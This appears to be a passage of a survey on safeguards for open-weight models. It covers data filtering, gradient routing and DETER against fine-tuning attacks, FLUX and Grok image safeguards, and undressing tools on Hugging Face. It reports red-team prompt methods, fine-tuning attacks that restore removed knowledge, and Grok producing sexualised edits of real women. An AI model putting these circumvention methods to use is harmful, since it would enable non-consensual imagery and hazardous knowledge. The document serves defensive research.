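Billions of tokens are too many to label by hand, so Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder to find 600 medical features in an existing language model. They marked tokens that strongly activated at least two of these features, along with neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They then trained a classifier with 224 million weights on these labels and ran it on the whole collection. Random labelling errors quickly weakened the filter. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, but the model then needs more training to reach the same general ability. Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

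Token removal made it easier to train a model to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and didn't refuse noticeably more of the others. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think a token-filtered model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. It was worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily have it refuse one and discuss the other.

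### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Every filter depends on labels, and a large model may learn from the few hazardous documents that the labels miss. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, deals with this by letting the model learn the material in a separate set of weights that the developer later deletes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version at Anthropic called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons for the subject, and treated three kinds of text differently:

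| Training text | Weights the model uses | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as something else | All but the reserved ones | All but the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The second row teaches the model to work without the reserved weights. When training ends, the developer sets those weights to zero.

The method improves on filtering in the third row. Once the reserved weights hold most of the biology, training on an unlabelled article about cells mainly changes those weights too, so deleting them removes most of what the model learned from the article. The team measured this in smaller models trained on English and Spanish, with the aim of removing the Spanish. One model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained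 on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. Filtering would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data, with their full effect on the model. The share of this effect that remained after deletion was smaller in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million weights.

The Wikipedia model then predicted biology text worse than filtered models with the same general ability. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology to bring it back to the level of an unfiltered model. The same was true of a model trained with a strict filter, which removed all articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model trained with only the biology articles removed needed 85 million tokens, and a model edited with RMU needed 13 million. The method was as hard to undo as the strict filter but kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. It took about 5 to 6% more computation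 to reach the same general ability.

The developer can keep a copy of the model from before the deletion, so one training run yields both a restricted and an unrestricted model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends this to several removable modules in one model. Its main example has 800 million weights and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The developer can switch on any combination for a given user, and switching on several at once didn't make the model worse. The largest model tested had five billion weights.

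### DETER: training against the removed text

A filter normally throws the hazardous text away. In DETER, Glarou and Jaggi put some of it to use. They train a model on filtered text as usual, but after every 50 steps they insert one that makes the model worse at predicting the removed text:

ordinary step: new weight = weight − η × (gradient on kept text)

suppression step: new weight = weight + c × η × (gradient on removed text)

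The gradient measures how fast the prediction error rises as the weight increases, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of a step. The number c multiplies the suppression step, and was 5 for most models. Suppose a weight is 0.50, its gradient on a removed document is 0.2 and η is 0.01. Ordinary training on that document would lower the weight to 0.498. With c = 5, the suppression step raises it to 0.50 + 5 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.51.

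This is gradient ascent, which tends to ruin a model that has already been trained. Here, the roughly 49 ordinary training steps between suppression steps repair most of the damage to other subjects. Glarou and Jaggi tried six more elaborate goals for the suppression steps, such as making the model's predictions uniform, and none worked as well.

Training programs adjust each gradient using a running record of earlier gradients. When the two kinds of step shared one record, the damage spread to biology. In a model with 224 million weights, the prediction error on biology text rose by 54.1 with a shared record, compared with 2.0 when each kind of step had its own. Sharing a record also made the suppression easier to undo.

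The target was again medicine. The filter removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of all tokens, and the suppression steps used the most medical quarter of those. The extra steps increased computation by about 2%, and the second record increased the memory needed by a third to a half.

Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did before fine-tuning. The table shows how many tokens this took, in millions.

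| Weights | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

DETER's advantage over filtering grew from about 3-fold in the smallest model to 20-fold in the largest, with little effect on general text. For the largest model, DETER used a lower c of 3 and a token filter that removed more. Suppression alone also helped, but combining it with filtering was clearly better.

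Even the best result is a small obstacle. The models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, which comes to roughly 20 billion for the largest:

2.09 million / 20 billion = about 0.0001, or 0.01%

At 40,960 tokens per step, the attacker needed about 51 steps against DETER and two or three against filtering alone.

DETER's lead over token filtering also depends on the test. In a longer attack of 16 million tokens on the largest model size, the DETER and token-filtered models ended up about equally bad at medical questions, though DETER stayed ahead of document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance.

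### Why filtering looks strong in one study and weak in the other

In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering held out for 10,000 steps. In DETER, an attacker undid it in two or three. The studies differ in almost every respect:

| | *Deep Ignorance* | DETER |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 6.9 billion | Up to 1.03 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 550 billion | About 20 billion in the largest model |
| Subject removed | Hazardous biology | Medicine |
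| Share removed | 5 to 9% of documents in the final mix | 20% of tokens |
| Sign of recovery | Right answers to questions | Prediction of PubMed text |
| Post-training rival | Circuit breaking on an unfiltered model | RMU on a filtered model |

Model size alone probably doesn't explain this. The models that Shilov and colleagues trained on filtered Wikipedia were about as small as the second model in the DETER study, but an attacker needed at least 85 million tokens to undo the filtering, about 700 times as many as for the DETER model.

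How each study measured recovery probably matters most. The unfiltered model in the DETER study had learned from educational web pages, not specifically from PubMed. Fine-tuning on PubMed teaches a model the style of research papers as well as their medical content, so a filtered model can catch up with the unfiltered one on PubMed text partly by learning the style. Learning the style would help less in the Wikipedia study, because its unfiltered model had trained on the same kind of article that the test used.

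Figures from the DETER study support this explanation. Glarou and Jaggi also measured how badly the models predicted the right answers to medical questions. Before fine-tuning, this error was 1.37 higher in the filtered model with 521 million weights than in the unfiltered model. When the filtered model had caught up on PubMed text, the error was 1.54 higher. Fine-tuning had completely undone the filter as measured on PubMed text, but the model still knew no more medicine as measured by the questions. *Deep Ignorance* used questions, so by its standard those two or three steps would hardly have counted as an attack.

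The attacks also differed in strength. Glarou and Jaggi tried several learning rates against each model and reported the one that worked fastest, while O'Brien and colleagues reported the average of four attacks at a single learning rate. As with TAR, reporting an average may make the defence look stronger than it is.

The papers also use RMU differently. RMU beats filtering in the DETER table only because Glarou and Jaggi added it to a model trained on filtered text. Shilov and colleagues tested RMU as an alternative to filtering, as did Rathi and Radford, and both teams found it the easiest method to undo. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, and undoing token removal took 13 times as many.

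## FLUX and Grok: filters in released image systems

Black Forest Labs, founded by several researchers behind Stable Diffusion, lets anyone download the weights of many of its FLUX image models. Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, offers Grok's image generator only as a hosted service. Both FLUX and Grok can edit photographs users upload, so people can misuse either to undress someone in a photo without consent. Black Forest Labs has to add most of its protections before release, while xAI can change Grok at any time.

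### How Black Forest Labs prepared FLUX

FLUX.1 Kontext is an editing model from 2025. According to Black Forest Labs' safety statement, reproduced on NVIDIA's catalogue page *FLUX.1-Kontext-dev*, Black Forest Labs filtered several kinds of "not safe for work" images out of the pretraining data. It also worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, a non-profit that fights online child abuse, to remove known abuse images from the data for later training. It then fine-tuned the model in several rounds to suppress certain concepts and behaviours. During this process, outside testers tried to get forbidden images out of 21 intermediate versions of the open and hosted models.

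The company extended this process for FLUX.2 [dev], which has 32 billion weights. According to the model card, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, the company began removing known abuse images before pretraining. The testers also tried attacks that combined several uploaded pictures, and the final outside test used about 2,800 prompts. FLUX.2 is no longer the newest version. FLUX 3 entered the EU market on 16 July 2026, according to Black Forest Labs (2026).

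Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) gives combined results for five open FLUX.2 models. The company commissioned the firm Cinder to test them and several rival open models with about 3,800 prompts. Some prompts asked for forbidden images directly, and others disguised the request or tried to assemble a forbidden image from harmless parts. Prompts that included a photograph might ask the model to undress the person, make them look younger or merge them with someone else. Human reviewers judged the results.

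The fine-tuning reduced the number of successful attacks by 77 to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models. The finished models also had less than a tenth as many weaknesses as other popular open models. The published chart shows each model's rate only relative to the worst one, Hunyuan Image 3.0, so the results support a ranking of the models but don't show how often attacks on FLUX.2 succeed. If Hunyuan failed on half the prompts, a model with a tenth of its failure rate would fail on 5%, and if Hunyuan failed on 10%, that model would fail on 1%.

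The evaluation also couldn't measure the effects of fine-tuning the models or adding a LoRA adapter. Black Forest Labs expects its safeguards to be harder to get around than those of other models, but offers no measurements. Such measurements would matter because *No Safe Dose* found that even fine-tuning on safe pictures made the image models it tested produce more unsafe ones.

### What is left after a download

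Black Forest Labs supplies filters with the code for FLUX.2 [dev], and the model's licence requires users to run filters or have people review the pictures. On its hosted service, the company runs the filters itself. In the hosted version of FLUX.1 Kontext, customers could adjust the filter for gore but not the ones for child abuse material and non-consensual sexual images.

| Safeguard | On the company's service | On someone else's computer |
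|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Stays in effect | Stays in effect until someone teaches the model the missing material |
| Fine-tuning against misuse | Stays in effect | Further training may weaken it |
| Filters on prompts and pictures | The company runs them | The user can delete them from the code |
| Marks that identify a picture as AI-generated | The company adds signed data to each file | The user can leave out the supplied watermarking code |
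| Terms of use | The company can close an account | The company has to find the misuse and demand that it stop |
| Repairs after release | The company can replace the model | Old copies remain in use |

Only the first two safeguards are in the weights. The licence backs the filters with a legal threat, and Black Forest Labs reserves the right to contact users at random to check that they have filters or reviewers in place. It can contact only the users it knows about, and the model's page on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows more than 223,000 downloads in a month, as well as 19 fine-tuned versions and 16 adapters.

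The two smallest FLUX.2 models come under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that doesn't require filters, so their protection depends almost entirely on the training. Nobody tested that training against further fine-tuning. Black Forest Labs reports that its small models had the fewest weaknesses in Cinder's tests, and it expects them to be the models people most often run on their own computers.

### Grok's restrictions, January to June 2026

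Grok is a chatbot that also answers requests publicly on the social network X. In May 2025, reports began to appear that users were getting it to edit photographs of women to replace their clothes with bikinis or lingerie. A user would reply to a woman's photograph with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the edited picture publicly.

By late December this had become a trend. On 2 January 2026 Reuters counted 102 attempts in ten minutes to put women in bikinis. During 24 hours of monitoring on 5 and 6 January, Grok produced an estimated 6,700 sexualised images an hour, 84 times as many as the five largest deepfake websites combined. Grok's separate website and app produced more graphic material. Researchers examined 800 items recovered from the website and app and judged that almost 10% showed realistic, very young-looking people in sexual activity.

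xAI responded with a series of restrictions:

| Date in 2026 | Restriction | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Grok's account on X makes pictures only for paying subscribers | Anyone could use the "Edit image" button on X, or Grok's own website and app |
| 14 January | xAI announces that X users can no longer have Grok put real people in revealing clothing | Verified X users could still do it, as could users of the website and app |
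| By 19 March | The website and app make pictures only for paying subscribers | Subscribers kept their access |

In June people were still using Grok to make sexual deepfakes, and Canada's privacy commissioner found that its image generator had broken the country's privacy law. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had blocked Grok in January. All three restored access within about three weeks, the last two after xAI promised or announced further safety measures.

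The restrictions of 9 January and 19 March changed only who could use the image generator. The 14 January restriction may have changed the model, but the results suggest that xAI added a check on certain requests instead. If xAI had retrained the model to refuse such edits, verified users and app users should have been refused too, unless xAI ran different models for different users.

All requests to Grok pass through computers that xAI controls, so the company could have applied the same check to every user and app. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reports that two other hosted services, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, refuse requests to undress someone. Grok's failure therefore doesn't show that external filters can't work on a hosted service.

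### The tools on Hugging Face

Hugging Face falls between these two cases. It stores models for download and hosts "Spaces", small web apps that let anyone run a model in a browser. As of July 2026 it had 2.9 million models and 1.5 million Spaces. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), written for the European non-profit AI Forensics, examined the Spaces in three ways.

They first collected the most popular Spaces for 14 kinds of task and had a language model read the source code of the Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% checked the finished picture, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded image. Joint Economic Committee (2026), a letter from US senator Margaret Wood Hassan to Hugging Face, gives the number of Spaces as nearly 500, so about 15 had a check. Most of these 15 used the safety checker that came with Stable Diffusion in 2022.

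The second test covered the models behind nine of the top-ranked image-editing Spaces. Bouchaud and Semenzin gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and asked for the same picture with her topless. Seven of the nine complied. The sample is small, but the researchers didn't disguise the request, so an ordinary user could presumably have got the same results. The other two models might also have complied with a disguised request.

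For the third test, the researchers set up image-editing Spaces of their own, which recorded requests and returned only an error message. In a week they received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages:

- 73% of the requests were sexual.
- Of the sexual requests, 83% asked to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 95% of those people were women.
- 6.7% of the sexual requests, or about 53, targeted a minor.
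- Only 3.6% of requests involved a recognisable public figure.

Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound for such Spaces, because they hadn't advertised theirs as sexual. But it could be too high. Users who get an error message may reword the request and try again, and the researchers deliberately recorded nothing that would let them count users. People whom ChatGPT and Gemini have turned away may also be more likely to end up on Hugging Face. The test is still good evidence that many people try to use general editing tools this way.

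### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face's rules prohibit nonconsensual sexual images and any sexual content involving minors. According to the Joint Economic Committee letter, the company reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards some developers use and said it was working on the problem. It also reportedly said it could not technically filter prompts or scan pictures across the whole platform. Paul Bouchaud disagreed, telling WIRED that Hugging Face could easily filter a Space's inputs and outputs. WIRED also found pages promoting undressing services. Some disappeared after WIRED contacted the company, but it couldn't establish whether that was why.

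Each Space runs its own code, which may make it hard to build a single filter for all of them. The platform could also test the Spaces themselves. On 5 August, AI Forensics added in *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) that it had built a prototype that automatically checks whether a Space can produce non-consensual sexual images, and had run it on Hugging Face. With such a test, a platform could remove a Space or require its developer to add a filter, without reading every user's prompts.

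Senator Hassan asked Hugging Face to explain by 20 August what it had tried and why platform-wide filtering was impossible. Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, reports that France's high commissioner for children referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom and Pharos (the police service for reporting illegal content).

A model removed from one platform can still be available on another. Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* describes a study of about 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of identifiable people, mostly variants of FLUX and Stable Diffusion. Civitai, a model-sharing site, promised to delete all the models in the study. But 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users uploaded more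 than 5,000 models to Hugging Face after Civitai banned them.

### Testing a modified model without making a picture

The AI Forensics researchers could test models by asking for a nude adult who didn't exist. In the United States, only law enforcement can lawfully test for child abuse images this way, and it may lack the money or technical skill. Kale and colleagues explain that hotlines such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children are allowed to store abuse images and train detectors on them, but not to generate new ones. Developers generally aren't allowed to store or generate them, so they test models on harmless stand-ins or skip the test.

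Abusers meanwhile fine-tune open models on their own computers, often with LoRA adapters. In July 2026 researchers at MIT, Boston University and Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, published a way to recognise such adapters without generating anything. WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* describes the method, called Gaussian probing:

1. The researchers feed random numbers into a model that has the adapter attached. They don't write a prompt.
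2. At several points inside the model, they record how the adapter changes the values.
3. They average these changes into a summary of what the adapter does.
4. They compare the summary with those of adapters already known to produce abuse images, other harmful images or safe ones.

The model never runs to the end, so it never produces a picture. The method can work with random input because an adapter adds the same values to a layer's weights whatever the input is. Adapters trained for similar purposes may therefore change the output in similar ways, even when the input is meaningless.

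In tests on three types of model, the method correctly identified every adapter made for child abuse images. A platform could therefore check adapters when users upload them. It would still have to watch for false alarms, since users publish thousands of model variants every month.

Gaussian probing also has a narrower scope than the AI Forensics test because it is meant to identify adapters that somebody has specialised for a purpose. The general editing models on Hugging Face produced fake nudes even though nobody had advertised them for that use, and an unmodified model has no adapter to examine.

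### What the law requires

EU law addresses both the people who make such images and the companies whose systems make them possible. A 2024 directive requires member states to criminalise making and then publishing fake sexual images of people without their consent. On 16 June 2026, the European Parliament approved an amendment to the AI Act, due to apply from 2 December. Bouchaud and Semenzin wrote when the amendment still needed formal adoption by member states' governments in the Council. They describe two prohibitions, one on AI systems designed to create non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material, and one on systems that lack reasonable safeguards against creating them.

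Stan reports criticism that the ban targets apps, while the tools are available upstream on Hugging Face. The second prohibition could cover a general editing tool with no safeguards, even if its developer never meant it to undress anyone. It's less clear who would be responsible when one company trains the model, another person builds a Space around it and Hugging Face hosts the result. It's also unclear whether a filter that users can delete would count as "reasonable". The rule as described doesn't require a particular filter or test, or a model that can't make the images.

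In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it a crime to create intimate images of adults without their consent. In January 2026, during the Grok scandal, the government announced that it would bring this offence into force and planned to ban undressing apps. WIRED reported in July that it aimed to do so by the end of the year. The offence applies to the person who makes the image and sets no requirements for how developers build models. Platforms have separate duties under the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires them to assess the risk of illegal content on their services and take proportionate steps against it. They can carry out this assessment without testing what a model can draw. Ofcom, the regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026.

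American federal law mostly applies after somebody has made an image. Developers and platforms must report and preserve any child abuse material they find, according to Kale and colleagues. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. None of these duties requires a filter on the model. The ban on generating child abuse images also prevents developers from testing directly whether a model can produce them. Kale and colleagues want lawmakers to let vetted institutions run that test securely.

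State officials have also put pressure on xAI. Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn authorities stepping in* cites a count of 37 state attorneys general who had taken action over Grok. Of these, 35 did so through an open letter demanding stronger measures against non-consensual sexual images.

Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* are more specific than any of these laws. They require a business that runs FLUX on its own computers either to filter out unlawful content or to review each output before passing it on. A business that breaks the terms could lose its licence, but that threat is unlikely to deter someone who downloads the model to abuse it.
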